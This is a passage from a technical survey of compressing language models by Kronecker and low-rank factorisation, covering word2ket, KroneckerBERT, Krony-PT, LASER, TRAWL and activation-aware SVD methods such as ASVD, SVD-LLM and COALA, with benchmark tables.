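Other matrices are better approximated with 1 × 4 blocks than with 2 × 2 blocks. A matrix with a 1 in each corner and zeros elsewhere has rank one, so 1 × 4 blocks reproduce it exactly, while a single product with 2 × 2 blocks leaves an error of 87%. But swapping the second and fourth rows, and then the second and fourth columns, moves all the ones into a single block, which makes the 2 × 2 factorisation exact too. The error of a Kronecker approximation can therefore depend on the order of the rows and columns, whereas the error of truncated SVD does not. In a trained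 network much of this order is arbitrary, because permuting the hidden units of a feed-forward layer leaves its function unchanged. *TQCompressor* (Abronin, Naumov and colleagues, 2024) uses this freedom by adding permutations to the factorisation.

### Word vectors from a few hundred numbers

The largest savings come from embedding tables. *word2ket* (Panahi, Arodz and Saeedi, 2019) represents a whole table as a sum of Kronecker products, often with more than two factors each. In its smallest question-answering model, four 19 × 5 matrices replace a table of 300 numbers for each of 118,655 words. Each word's position in the vocabulary is in effect a four-digit number in base 19. Each digit selects a row from one matrix, and the Kronecker product of the four rows is the word's vector.

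The four matrices hold 380 numbers in place of 35.6 million, and the model's F1 score on SQuAD fell by less than two points, to 70.65. A larger version with 24,840 numbers lost half a point. Training took 5.8 hours with an ordinary table, 7.4 hours with the larger version and 9 hours with the smaller. The losses were also small on summarisation, scored with Rouge-1, and translation, scored with BLEU. Both scores measure overlap with a reference text.

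| Task | Numbers in the table | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Summarising news (Rouge-1) | 7.8 million | 35.8 |
| | 70,000 | 35.2 |
| | 224 | 34.1 |
| German to English (BLEU) | 8.2 million | 26.4 |
| | 71,600 | 25.3 |
| | 9,600 | 25.0 |

As with ALBERT, these results involve no approximation error, because Panahi and colleagues trained the factors from random values together with the rest of the model. The 380 numbers can't store much about the meanings of 118,655 words, and words that share three of their four digits get related vectors even if their meanings are unrelated. The network above the table must have learned to compensate, or the tasks need little more from the table than a way to tell words apart. Testing a frozen table of random vectors would help distinguish these explanations.

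### Factorising BERT and GPT-2

In *KroneckerBERT*, Tahaei, Charlaix and colleagues (2021) replaced each large matrix in a trained BERT, including the embedding table, attention projections and feed-forward matrices, with a single Kronecker product. When several block shapes gave the compression they wanted, they chose the one that needed the fewest arithmetic operations. They did not consider weight error when choosing the shape, but they did use the approximation algorithm to set the factors' starting values from BERT's weights.

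They then retrained the model by distillation, training the compressed model to imitate the original. They first distilled on 5% of English Wikipedia for three epochs (passes over the data), minimising the squared difference between the two models' embeddings, attention scores and feed-forward outputs. Then they distilled again on each task. The retraining therefore minimises a kind of output error at every layer, but it does not constrain the weights to stay close to the original ones.

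In the table, GLUE is the average score over the benchmark's tasks. One task, CoLA, is to judge whether a sentence is grammatical, and it is scored as a correlation. It is unrelated to the training method of the same name.

| Model | Parameters | Share removed | GLUE | MNLI | CoLA | SQuAD F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | 108.5 million | – | 79.5 | 83.9 | 52.8 | 88.0 |
| KroneckerBERT, larger | 14.3 million | 87% | 76.1 | 82.9 | 31.2 | 84.2 |
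| KroneckerBERT, smaller | 5.7 million | 95% | 73.1 | 79.4 | 25.8 | 77.8 |

The larger version lost 3.4 points on average, 2.4 of them from CoLA, a test of grammar. It scored within a point of BERT on natural language inference, but its CoLA score was two-fifths lower than BERT's. A single measure of how closely it approximated BERT could not have predicted both results.

The larger version needs a quarter of BERT's arithmetic operations but ran slower than BERT on two smartphones and a server processor, because the small multiplications have to run one after another. The smaller version was about twice as fast as BERT on the phones and 1.1 times as fast on the server processor.

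Distillation raised accuracy by between 9 and 18 points, depending on the task. Tahaei and colleagues trained the larger version with and without each stage and measured accuracy on development data:

| Distilled on Wikipedia | Distilled on the task | MNLI | SST-2 | MRPC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No | No | 66.0 | 81.3 | 68.3 |
| No | Yes | 80.7 | 86.2 | 70.3 |
| Yes | No | 77.0 | 87.2 | 78.2 |
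| Yes | Yes | 82.8 | 90.6 | 86.6 |

Edalati, Tahaei and colleagues (2022), in *Kronecker Decomposition for GPT Compression*, applied a similar method to GPT-2. They started their model, KnGPT2, from the Kronecker approximation, distilled it lightly on a small part of the training data, and then distilled it on each task. They report that it clearly outperformed DistilGPT2, an earlier distilled version of GPT-2, at a similar number of parameters. Abronin and colleagues used TQCompressor to reduce GPT-2 from 124 to 81 million parameters, with distillation on 3.1% of OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. They report better results than both DistilGPT2 and KnGPT2.

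Ben Ayad and colleagues object to both the parameter counts and the training figures. GPT-2 uses one matrix as both embedding table and output head. The two compressed models store the output head separately, but their reported parameter counts omit it. With it included, each has about 119 million parameters, only 4% fewer than GPT-2. Only every other block is factorised, so more than half of each model is unchanged from GPT-2. This makes it much less surprising that about 3% of the data was enough for training.

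Krony-PT factorises only the feed-forward matrices in GPT-2's 12 blocks. These matrices hold 45% of the model's parameters. Ben Ayad and colleagues retrained the factorised model by ordinary next-token prediction for three or four epochs of OpenWebText, plus one more at a very low learning rate, on a single GPU. They measured perplexity on Wikipedia text and on LAMBADA, a set of passages from novels.

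| Model | Parameters | WikiText-103 | LAMBADA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 29.2 | 45.3 |
| KnGPT2 | 119 million | 41.0 | 67.6 |
| TQCompressor | 119 million | 40.3 | 64.7 |
| Krony-PT, pruning start | 96 million | 38.2 | 54.5 |
| Krony-PT, Van Loan start | 96 million | 42.0 | 64.9 |
| Krony-PT, four products | 92 million | 40.8 | 60.7 |
| Krony-PT, one product | 82 million | 42.7 | 61.0 |
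| Krony-PT, two products | 80 million | 41.1 | 66.9 |
| DistilGPT2 | 82 million | 44.5 | 76.0 |

Krony-PT had lower perplexity than DistilGPT2 at the same size, but far higher perplexity than GPT-2 even with only 23% of the parameters removed. The ranking of its versions also depended on the text. The 80-million-parameter version had lower perplexity than the 82-million one on Wikipedia but higher perplexity on LAMBADA. Krony-PT was tested only on perplexity, so these results don't show whether either ranking would hold for task accuracy.

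### What the starting approximation contributes

The two 96-million-parameter versions of Krony-PT differ only in the starting values of their factors. Both represent each feed-forward matrix as the Kronecker product of a half-size matrix and a vector of two numbers. One version takes its starting values from the Van Loan algorithm. The other uses pruning, keeping every second row of the original matrix as the large factor and setting the vector to (1, 0.1), so that each dropped row starts as a copy of its neighbour scaled by 0.1.

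The weight error of the Van Loan start follows from the norms that Ben Ayad and colleagues report. One matrix had a norm of 216 in GPT-2 and 153 in the approximation. The squares of the kept part and the error add up to the square of the original norm, so the error is about 152, or 71% of the original. This is nearly the largest error possible, because blocks of two entries give R(W) only two singular values, and dropping one of two equal values would leave an error of about 71%. The four-product version is also close to its worst case. Its 3 × 3 blocks give nine singular values, and keeping four preserved about 67.6% of the norm, compared with 66.7% if all nine were equal.

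At these block shapes, GPT-2's weights have almost no Kronecker structure for the algorithm to find. When the two singular values are equal, any vector of two numbers does as well as the best one, so the pruning start also has a weight error of about 71%. Yet after full training, the pruned version's perplexity was 9% lower than the Van Loan version's on WikiText-103 and 16% lower on LAMBADA. The starting point therefore made a lasting difference that was not reflected in the weight error. This may be because pruning leaves half the rows intact, whereas the Van Loan vector can blend pairs of unrelated rows.

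Ben Ayad and colleagues also scale up the Van Loan approximation before training to match the original norm, since it has only about two-thirds of that norm. This improves the model but increases the weight error, from about 74% to about 80% for the four-product version. That version still beat the 96-million-parameter Van Loan model, which is larger and started closer to the original. Its perplexity on LAMBADA was 68.4 against 77.0 after one epoch and 60.7 against 64.9 after full training, so further training removed about half of the gap. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of scaling, because the number of products also changes, and Ben Ayad and colleagues acknowledge that the training settings may not have been the best ones for the baseline.

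In *Exploring Extreme Parameter Compression for Pre-trained Language Models*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2022) give stronger evidence against using the starting approximation to predict accuracy. They cut BERT's attention and feed-forward matrices into 144 square blocks and factorised them together, so that the blocks share most of their parameters. This removed 86% of the parameters outside the embedding table. After two stages of distillation, the compressed model averaged 82.6 on GLUE, against 82.7 for BERT. A version with 98% removed scored 80.8.

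When they fine-tuned the same factorisation without distillation, the average fell to 47.3. Accuracy was 35.6% on MNLI and 49.9% on SST-2, about what guessing would give, so ordinary fine-tuning could not make use of whatever the approximation had kept of BERT.

Banaei and colleagues cite Ren and colleagues for the finding that a randomly initialised compressed BERT nearly matched one initialised from the decomposition. The citation is accurate, but the evidence is thin because Ren and colleagues make the statement in an appendix and give no scores for it. They also report there that adding a training penalty that pulled the reconstructed weights towards the original ones made the results worse, and that the weights the model finally learned were far from the originals. They conclude that the compressed model should match the original's predictions rather than its weights.

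Distillation explains why Ren and colleagues did not need a good initialisation, while Krony-PT did. In distillation, the original model supplies targets for every training example, so the factorised model can recover lost information from the original's outputs. Krony-PT learns only from the next token of ordinary text, so whatever its factors keep from GPT-2 is harder to replace. The degree of compression probably matters as well. At 86% compression, the factors keep so little of the original that initialising them from a decomposition gives little advantage. Neither study tests random initialisation at mild compression, where it ought to be a greater handicap.

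Even with a random start, the choice of block shape matters because it determines which matrices the factors can represent. *Kronecker Product Attention* (2026) compares block shapes in models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, trained from scratch. It applies Kronecker products to the keys and values that a model stores for each earlier token during generation, not to the weights. In a model with 353 million parameters, two splits that need the same amount of memory averaged 52.9% and 52.3% on nine multiple-choice benchmarks. At 773 million parameters, the corresponding splits averaged 55.1% and 53.8%. Both splits scored higher than ordinary attention, which averaged 50.1% at the smaller size and 52.5% at the larger. The gaps between splits are small and may be partly noise, but the same orientation scored higher at both sizes.

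The starting weight error matters most when no training follows. Banaei and colleagues removed 90% of the parameters in BERT's key projections with a Kronecker product and got a perplexity of around 1,500, against less than 50 for their autoencoder. The starting error can also matter when retraining is light and most of the model is intact, as in KnGPT2, although no experiment there isolates its effect. Long distillation at high compression seems to remove that effect. Between these cases, the initial factorisation still affects the result, but a short training run predicts the result better than the weight error does. The four-product version of Krony-PT, for example, led after one epoch and stayed ahead until the end of training.

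## LASER: accuracy that rises as the approximation worsens

In most of the cases so far, factorising a matrix reduced accuracy, and retraining at best restored it. Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023), in *The Truth is in There*, found that truncating a single matrix of a trained model, without retraining, can make the model answer more questions correctly.

Sharma and colleagues' method, LASER (layer-selective rank reduction), has three settings: the type of matrix, the layer, and the share of the full rank to keep. Early tests showed small gains from attention projections, so the main search covers only the input and output matrices of the feed-forward layers. It tries every layer and seven shares between 90% and 1%. GPT-J, an open model from 2021 with 6 billion parameters, has 28 layers, which gives 392 candidates. For each one, LASER applies truncated SVD to that matrix alone and measures accuracy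 on 20% of the task's questions. Sharma and colleagues choose the best candidate without considering approximation error, then report its accuracy on the other 80%.

The table gives LASER's results for GPT-J. CounterFact and WikidataQA ask for facts, such as a person's mother tongue, and HotPotQA asks questions that need several facts. FEVER and TruthfulQA ask whether a statement is true. The two Bios tasks ask for a person's gender or profession from a short biography, and the epistemic reasoning task asks whether one sentence about people's beliefs follows from another. The loss is the average negative log-probability of the correct answer. The chosen matrix in every row is a feed-forward input matrix, and the layers are numbered from 0 to 27.

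| Task | Accuracy | With LASER | Loss | With LASER | Layer | Rank kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CounterFact | 13.1% | 24.0% | 5.78 | 5.05 | 27 | 1% |
| WikidataQA | 51.8% | 65.9% | 3.52 | 2.86 | 27 | 1% |
| HotPotQA | 19.6% | 19.5% | 3.40 | 3.39 | 27 | 10% |
| FEVER | 50.2% | 56.2% | 1.24 | 1.27 | 24 | 1% |
| TruthfulQA | 54.9% | 55.6% | 1.02 | 1.01 | 7 | 80% |
| Bios Gender | 70.9% | 97.5% | 3.86 | 4.20 | 14 | 1% |
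| Bios Profession | 75.6% | 82.1% | 4.64 | 4.91 | 18 | 1% |
| Epistemic reasoning | 37.1% | 38.3% | 0.74 | 0.62 | 26 | 1% |

Sharma and colleagues ran the same tasks on Llama 2 7B and on RoBERTa, a retrained version of BERT. Accuracy rose in 22 of the 24 combinations of model and task.

On CounterFact, accuracy climbed steadily as LASER removed more of the matrix and the weight error grew, and declined only when 99.95% of the components were gone. Removing the whole matrix could still give higher accuracy than the original model, though not higher than the truncated one. The best settings kept far fewer singular values than the matrix's effective rank, an estimate of how many of them matter, so the discarded part was not negligible.

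Truncating an input matrix also worsened perplexity, which rose from 4.8 to 5.0 on held-out text from the Pile, the dataset GPT-J was trained on. In six of the 24 combinations, even the loss on the task itself got worse while accuracy rose. On Bios Gender, the loss rose from 3.86 to 4.20, which corresponds to the average probability of the correct word falling from about 2.1% to about 1.5%, but the truncated model ranked that word above the word for the other gender far more often.

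The original model has zero distance from itself, so a predictor that assumes a smaller distance means higher accuracy can never predict that an approximation will beat the original. This does little harm when the original is the best available model for the task, but LASER reports cases in which it is not.

However, LASER produces a different model for each task. The eight rows of the table use seven different settings, and choosing them requires labelled answers. Sharma and colleagues first wrote that the method needs no additional parameters or data, but the conference version, Sharma, Ash and Misra (2024), changes "no" to "minimal". LASER also removes few parameters. One feed-forward matrix holds about 1% of GPT-J's parameters and 0.7% of Llama 2 7B's. For RoBERTa on three tasks, the best setting keeps 80% or 90% of the rank, and at those ranks the factors have roughly as many parameters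 as the original matrix, or more. LASER is closer to an edit than to compression, though later papers use it as a compression baseline.

### What truncation removes

Sharma and colleagues attribute the gains to denoising. They argue that the components with small singular values hold conflicting answers that combine to produce a generic word, and that removing them lets the model output a fact it learned only weakly. As evidence, they counted how often the Pile mentions both the subject and the answer of each CounterFact question. The questions that GPT-J answered correctly only after truncation were mostly about facts that are rare in the Pile.

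Second, they rebuilt the matrix from the discarded components alone. On the questions that LASER corrected, the original model had usually answered with a word such as "the" or "of". With only the discarded components, the model gave either such a word or a wrong answer of the right type, such as the wrong language when the question asked for a language. They also report that deleting the smallest entries of the matrix, with no SVD, raised accuracy on CounterFact by a similar amount, so the effect does not depend on singular values specifically.

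Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, interpret the generic words differently. They gave Pythia-1B the prompt "Madrid is located in". Truncating one feed-forward matrix cut the probability of "the" from 50% to 3% and raised that of "Spain" from 8% to 30%. But "the" often follows "in", so the discarded part of the matrix held a true regularity of English. Removing only noise should have lowered perplexity or left it unchanged.

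The LASER paper reproduces the effect in a two-layer transformer. In the training sequences, a trigger token came before the right answer half the time and before a fixed filler token the other half. The trained model predicted the filler about half the time. Deleting its second feed-forward layer raised the probability of the right answer to about 0.98. The paper also proves, for a simplified model, that the feed-forward layer can learn the filler from a few sequences, while attention needs more sequences as the vocabulary grows.

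A second proof concerns a single matrix that must store both the right answers and the filler. When there are two possible answers, training puts the filler in the direction with the smaller singular value, which truncated SVD drops.

This account also fits the evidence from rare facts. When a model has seen a fact only a few times, it gives the answer a low probability, well below that of "the", so suppressing "the" would help most with rare facts.

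Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, found a similar effect without truncating anything. In GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2, the last layer lowers the probability of the correct fact. Its attention heads add frequent tokens such as "and", and its feed-forward layer pushes the residual stream towards an average token. This is probably because training heavily penalises confident wrong answers, so hedging reduces the loss. When they cancelled both effects in GPT-2 small, the probability of the right capital city rose from 5.5% to 25.9%. On three of the question-answering tasks, the matrix LASER chose in GPT-J was also in the last layer.

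Part of the gain may therefore come from how the tests score answers. Without truncation, Pythia-1B continues the prompt with "the north of Spain", which is correct, but a test that scores only the first token marks it wrong. Sharma and colleagues scored GPT-J on CounterFact by one token. Scoring can't explain the whole gain, because on WikidataQA GPT-J wrote up to ten tokens and still gained 14 points. Chen and colleagues point out that a better prompt can have the same effect as truncation. After "Madrid is located in the country of", the untruncated model predicts "Spain".

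Some of the other gains look like a change in which label the model favours. On TruthfulQA, RoBERTa scored 56.2% both with and without LASER, and Llama 2 rose from 50.5% to the same 56.2%. The task has only two labels, "true" and "false", so 56.2% is probably the score for always giving the more common one. Epistemic reasoning also has two labels, and RoBERTa and GPT-J both started at 37.1%. If that is the score for always giving the rarer label, always giving the other would score 62.9%, and Llama 2's rise from 44.8% to 63.4% puts it only half a point above that score. This explanation doesn't fit Bios Gender and the factual tasks, where the gains are too large or there are too many possible answers.

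### Truncating a stack of matrices

Luo, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *TRAWL*, apply the same idea to several matrices at once. They stack the two feed-forward matrices of a layer, after transposing one so that the shapes match, or the four attention projections, which already have the same shape. The stack is a tensor with three indices, and they approximate it in one of two ways. The CP format is a sum of R terms, each the outer product of three vectors, so that the entry at position (i, j, l) is

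a₁(i)b₁(j)c₁(l) + … + a_R(i)b_R(j)c_R(l).

The matrices in the stack share the vectors a and b and differ only in the weights c. The Tucker format instead multiplies a small core tensor by one factor matrix for each index. Luo and colleagues put the approximated matrices back into the model, measure accuracy, restore the originals and move on to the next layer.

| Model and task | Original | LASER | TRAWL, CP | TRAWL, Tucker |
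| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RoBERTa, WikidataQA | 28.0% | 30.7% | 43.5% | 41.0% |
| RoBERTa, Bios Profession | 64.5% | 72.5% | 73.1% | 71.5% |
| RoBERTa, HotPotQA | 6.1% | 6.7% | 6.3% | 6.6% |
| GPT-J, WikidataQA | 51.8% | 65.9% | 68.1% | 66.3% |
| GPT-J, Bios Profession | 75.6% | 82.1% | 82.4% | 79.6% |
| GPT-J, HotPotQA | 19.6% | 19.5% | 20.0% | 19.7% |

The CP version beat LASER in five of the six comparisons, but only RoBERTa's gain on WikidataQA is large. There, accuracy rose 15 points over the original model while the loss got slightly worse, from 9.07 to 9.25. LASER lowered the loss to 7.69 but raised accuracy much less, so choosing between the two methods by loss would have meant picking the less accurate one.

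As with LASER, the gains came from feed-forward matrices in the last layers, while stacking attention projections helped little and sometimes hurt. TensorLLM, however, reports accuracy gains from applying the Tucker format to attention layers. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they can choose the layer and matrices only by brute force, and that they have no reliable way to choose the rank R.

### Newer models and longer prompts

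In *Enhancing In-Context Learning Performance with just SVD-Based Weight Pruning*, Yao, Hu and colleagues (2024) independently confirmed the basic effect on two of the original models, GPT-J and Llama 2 7B. They truncated the first two and last two layers, one layer at a time, and tested the models on three tasks with a few worked examples in the prompt. Heavily truncating one of the last two layers often raised accuracy, and in some cases accuracy was highest with 99.5% of the singular values removed. Truncating one of the first two layers as heavily reduced accuracy to 50%, the same as guessing.

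One explanation of the gains treats the examples in the prompt as training data for an implicit gradient descent, and bounds how well the result generalises. The analysis mainly covers simplified, linear attention, so it does little to explain the gains in the feed-forward layers, where LASER works best.

Results on more recent models are weaker. Chen and colleagues applied LASER to Phi-3 and two versions of Llama 3.1 8B and tested them on GSM8K, where the model has to write out its working. The columns give the number of worked examples in the prompt, for which eight is standard.

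| Model | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-3 | 56.0% | 72.2% | 78.2% | 82.7% |
| Phi-3 with LASER | 66.1% | 74.4% | 77.0% | 82.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.7% | 50.0% | 57.6% | 56.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with LASER | 46.1% | 50.7% | 55.9% | 53.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.6% | 74.7% | 78.5% | 79.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with LASER | 73.6% | 75.6% | 77.7% | 77.0% |

LASER helped all three models with one or two examples and hurt all three with four or eight. It never raised a model's best score. A plausible reason is that the worked examples already steer the model away from generic continuations, so truncation only does harm.

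Removing selected singular values can affect narrow tasks more than removing the smallest ones. *Eigenpruning* (Vergara-Browne, Soto and Aizawa, 2024) reports that this approach raised the accuracy of Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, from 13.75% to 97.50% on a small synthetic set of multiplications. The ability was evidently already present in the model but unused.

If the denoising account is right, small singular values are mostly noise. Random matrix theory makes this precise by predicting the range of singular values that a matrix of random numbers would have. Berlyand, Sandier and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Accuracy in Deep Learning Using Random Matrix Theory*, removed singular values below the top of that range while training small image classifiers, and some of the classifiers became more accurate.

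Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, found that using this threshold would be a mistake in language models. Some feed-forward matrices in BERT, Pythia and Llama 3.1 8B have singular values both below and above the range expected of a random matrix, and the directions at both extremes line up with those in which the layer's inputs vary. The researchers sorted the singular values of Pythia's matrices into ten equal groups by size and removed one group at a time from all matrices of one type. In the feed-forward matrices, removing the smallest tenth raised perplexity more than removing a tenth from the middle.

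Removing small singular values does more damage after fine-tuning. When Staats and colleagues removed the smallest tenth from BERT and then fine-tuned it on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy hardly changed. When they fine-tuned first and then removed the smallest tenth, accuracy fell sharply. They suggest that LASER succeeded because Sharma and colleagues tested models without additional fine-tuning. However, the fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct still gained a point from LASER with one or two examples. The experiments also differ in scope. LASER changes one matrix already found to be safe to cut, while Staats and colleagues changed the same kind of matrix in every layer, or nearly all of the model's matrices at once.

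Spreading the rank reduction over a whole model usually removes the accuracy gain. *Low-Rank Compression of Language Models via Differentiable Rank Selection* (2025) compares four ways of allocating ranks when compression removes 10% of the parameters. Cutting every matrix of Llama 2 7B at the same rate lowered its MMLU score from 41.3% to 26.3%. The best allocation kept it at 37.8% and raised one of the other four scores, from 31.4% to 33.4%. On Llama 3 8B, all four allocations lowered all five scores, with MMLU falling from 62.1% to 49.7% at best.

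## Activation-aware SVD: from weight error to output error

LASER truncated one matrix at a time, but plain SVD fails when it truncates every matrix at once. In *SVD-LLM*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) used plain SVD to remove 20% of the parameters of LLaMA-7B, the predecessor of Llama 2 7B. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.7 to 20,061, not far from the 32,000 that uniform guessing over the vocabulary would give.

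Later SVD methods multiply W by a scaling matrix S, truncate the singular values of the product, and multiply by S⁻¹ to undo the scaling. FWSVD builds S from gradients, ASVD from the average size of each layer input, and SVD-LLM from the full covariance of those inputs.

### Scaling before truncating

In *Language model compression with weighted low-rank factorization*, Hsu, Hua and colleagues (2022) looked for the cause of the failure in a BERT model fine-tuned on STS-B, a task of rating how similar two sentences are. They sorted each matrix's singular values into ten equal groups by size and removed one group at a time from every layer. Removing the largest tenth lowered the score by 25.4%. The loss shrank steadily to 0.1% for the ninth group, but rose to 4.9% for the tenth, which holds the smallest singular values and is the group plain SVD removes first.

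Hsu and colleagues introduced Fisher-weighted SVD (FWSVD), which Banaei and colleagues later applied to BERT's token table. It minimises the sum of squared weight errors, with each error multiplied by the weight's Fisher information, estimated as the average squared gradient of the task loss. This problem has no closed-form solution when each weight has its own importance, so Hsu and colleagues give every weight in a row the same importance, the sum of the Fisher information over that row. If D is the diagonal matrix of the square roots of these sums, the solution is to truncate the SVD of DW and multiply the result on the left by D⁻¹.

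In FWSVD's notation, each row of W corresponds to one input. The gradient for a weight is its input multiplied by the gradient at its output, so rows with large inputs tend to get large importance. FWSVD therefore takes the inputs into account without measuring them directly.

Hsu and colleagues kept a third of the ranks in BERT's linear layers, which cut the model from 109.5 to 66.5 million parameters. The average score over eight tasks fell from 85.4 to 39.0 with plain SVD and to 58.2 with FWSVD. Fine-tuning afterwards raised these to 81.6 and 83.6, again removing most of the difference. FWSVD scored better even though its weight error was larger for almost every group of singular values they removed. Its main limitation is that it needs a specific task and training data for that task. Hsu and colleagues recommend it for models already fine-tuned on one task, not for general ones.

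*ASVD* (Yuan, Shang and colleagues, 2023) drops the gradients and tries to reduce output error directly. In large language models, a few input coordinates are far larger than the rest, so a small error in the weights that multiply them causes a large error in the output. ASVD runs a small text sample through the model and sets each diagonal entry of S to the average absolute value of the corresponding input coordinate, raised to a power α. Xu gives 0.5 as the typical α. This scaling is quick to compute, but it is a rule of thumb and does not minimise the output error.

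### The whitening solution

SVD-LLM minimises the output error. These papers write the inputs as the columns of X, so the layer computes WX, and the goal is to find the rank-k matrix Ŵ that minimises ‖WX − ŴX‖.

1. The squared error equals the trace of (W − Ŵ)XXᵀ(W − Ŵ)ᵀ. The calibration data therefore matter only through XXᵀ, which is the covariance of the inputs (without subtracting the mean) times the number of tokens.
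2. Factor this matrix as XXᵀ = SSᵀ. SVD-LLM uses the Cholesky factorisation, in which S is triangular. The squared error is then ‖WS − ŴS‖².
3. If S has an inverse, ŴS can be any matrix of rank k. By the Eckart–Young theorem, the best choice is the truncated SVD of WS.
4. Multiply by S⁻¹ to get Ŵ.

The transformed inputs S⁻¹X are uncorrelated and all have the same variance, which is why this step is called whitening. The output error is now the square root of the sum of the squared singular values dropped, so dropping the smallest ones minimises it. With ASVD, dropping the smallest singular values may not minimise the output error. In an example from Wang and colleagues, dropping ASVD's smallest singular value, 0.1, gives an output error of 1.1, while dropping 0.9 gives 0.7.

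A diagonal matrix W has entries 3 and 1, and its two inputs are uncorrelated, with mean zero and variances 0.01 and 1 respectively. The approximation to W can have rank at most one.

| Choice | Weight error | Expected squared output error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep the 3 | 1 | 1² × 1 = 1 |
| Keep the 1 | 3 | 3² × 0.01 = 0.09 |

Plain SVD keeps the 3 because that gives the smaller weight error. In whitening, the entries of S are the square roots of the variances, 0.1 and 1, so WS has entries 0.3 and 1. Truncation drops the 0.3, whose square is the 0.09 in the table. Multiplying by S⁻¹ then leaves a matrix with entries 0 and 1.

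ASVD also gets this example right, but only just. If the inputs are normally distributed and α is 0.5, the scaled entries are 0.85 and 0.89, so it keeps the 1. If the 3 were a 4, the scaled entries would be 1.13 and 0.89, and ASVD would keep the 4. The squared output error would then be 1, whereas keeping the 1 would give 0.16. Correlated inputs cause a further problem, because a diagonal S scales each input separately.

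### Four methods on LLaMA-7B

Wang and colleagues compared the methods using 256 passages from WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles, as calibration data. C4 is a collection of web pages. Accuracy is the average over seven multiple-choice tests of commonsense, school science and mathematics.

| Share removed | Method | Perplexity, WikiText-2 | Perplexity, C4 | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
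| 0% | Original | 5.68 | 7.34 | 52% |
| 20% | SVD | 20,061 | 18,800 | 31% |
| 20% | FWSVD | 1,727 | 1,511 | 32% |
| 20% | ASVD | 11.14 | 15.93 | 43% |
| 20% | SVD-LLM | 7.94 | 15.84 | 44% |
| 40% | SVD | 52,489 | 47,774 | 30% |
| 40% | FWSVD | 18,156 | 12,847 | 30% |
| 40% | ASVD | 1,407 | 1,109 | 30% |
| 40% | SVD-LLM | 13.11 | 49.83 | 37% |
| 60% | SVD | 105,474 | 106,976 | 30% |
| 60% | FWSVD | 32,194 | 29,292 | 30% |
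| 60% | ASVD | 57,057 | 43,036 | 29% |
| 60% | SVD-LLM | 42.30 | 246.89 | 31% |

Guessing would average about 31% on these tests, since four have four options, two have two and one has five. Plain SVD and FWSVD therefore score about the same as guessing once 20% of the parameters are removed, while SVD-LLM keeps only about three-fifths of the original model's margin over guessing. At 60%, SVD-LLM's perplexity is about 1/2,500 of plain SVD's, but its accuracy is also no better than guessing.

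With 20% removed, SVD-LLM's advantage over ASVD is also smaller than its perplexity on WikiText-2 suggests. Its perplexity is 29% lower than ASVD's on WikiText-2, the source of the calibration text, but less than 1% lower on C4, and its accuracy is one point higher. With 30% removed, perplexity on WikiText-2 is 51 for ASVD and 9.6 for SVD-LLM, but accuracy is 38% for ASVD and 40% for SVD-LLM.

Some of ASVD's strength at mild compression comes from its search for a suitable rank for each matrix, rather than from its scaling. SVD-LLM cuts all matrices equally. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Compression via the Nested Activation-Aware Decomposition*, tested ASVD's scaling apparently without that search, and got a perplexity of 92 at 20% removed, not 11. From 40% upwards, SVD-LLM also refits one factor of each matrix to the inputs from the layers already compressed. At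 60% this cut perplexity from 67 to 42, but at 20% it raised perplexity slightly.

Light fine-tuning narrows the gap between the methods, as it did for BERT. With 40% of the parameters removed, fine-tuning with small added matrices (LoRA) lowered perplexity from 1,407 to 14.9 for ASVD and from 13.1 to 10.7 for SVD-LLM.

### Computing the minimum without an inverse

Step 3 of the derivation requires S to be invertible, which it may not be. For example, if two inputs of a layer are always equal, XXᵀ is singular and S⁻¹ does not exist. The problem is still easy, because one of the two inputs is redundant.

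Nearly singular matrices are a more common difficulty. Forming XXᵀ squares the singular values of X, and single-precision arithmetic keeps only about seven digits. A direction whose singular value is less than about a three-thousandth of the largest is therefore lost in rounding, and inverting S magnifies the rounding error. *COALA* (Parkina and Rakhuba, 2025) found that several layers of a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 model have inputs this close to singular. It compared the usual ways of computing the solution with a double-precision reference, and those that form XXᵀ had large errors at every rank. These include the Cholesky version in SVD-LLM and the version that *COALA* attributes to *SVD-LLM V2* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2025), which factors XXᵀ by SVD and chooses how much to remove from each matrix separately.

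COALA avoids both steps. Let U hold the k leading left singular vectors of the output WX, and set

Ŵ = UUᵀW.

COALA sets Ŵ = UUᵀW, where the columns of U are the top k left singular vectors of WX, so the formula contains no inverse. ŴX is then the truncated SVD of WX, and no matrix of rank k can approximate WX more closely. X can have hundreds of thousands of columns, so COALA first reduces it with a QR decomposition, which can process the data in pieces. COALA took 1,811 seconds to compress Llama 3 8B, half as long as SVD-LLM.

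Swift-SVD, by Qi and colleagues, uses the same formula with rows and columns exchanged. It adds up the covariance of the layer's outputs as the text passes through, then performs one eigendecomposition. This also squares the singular values, but the method inverts nothing afterwards, and rounding loses only directions that truncation would drop anyway. The same decomposition works for every rank. Compressing a model to three different sizes took 753 seconds, compared with 2,213 for SVD-LLM.

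In exact arithmetic, SVD-LLM's whitening, Swift-SVD and COALA without its optional extra term all reach the same output error, given the same data and ranks. Any difference in accuracy between them must therefore come from rounding or the set-up. On random 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, SVD-LLM's error was 1.6% above the minimum, while Swift-SVD reached the minimum. On Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, COALA's stable arithmetic raised the average over seven tests from 42.7% to 43.3%, with gains on three tests and losses on two.

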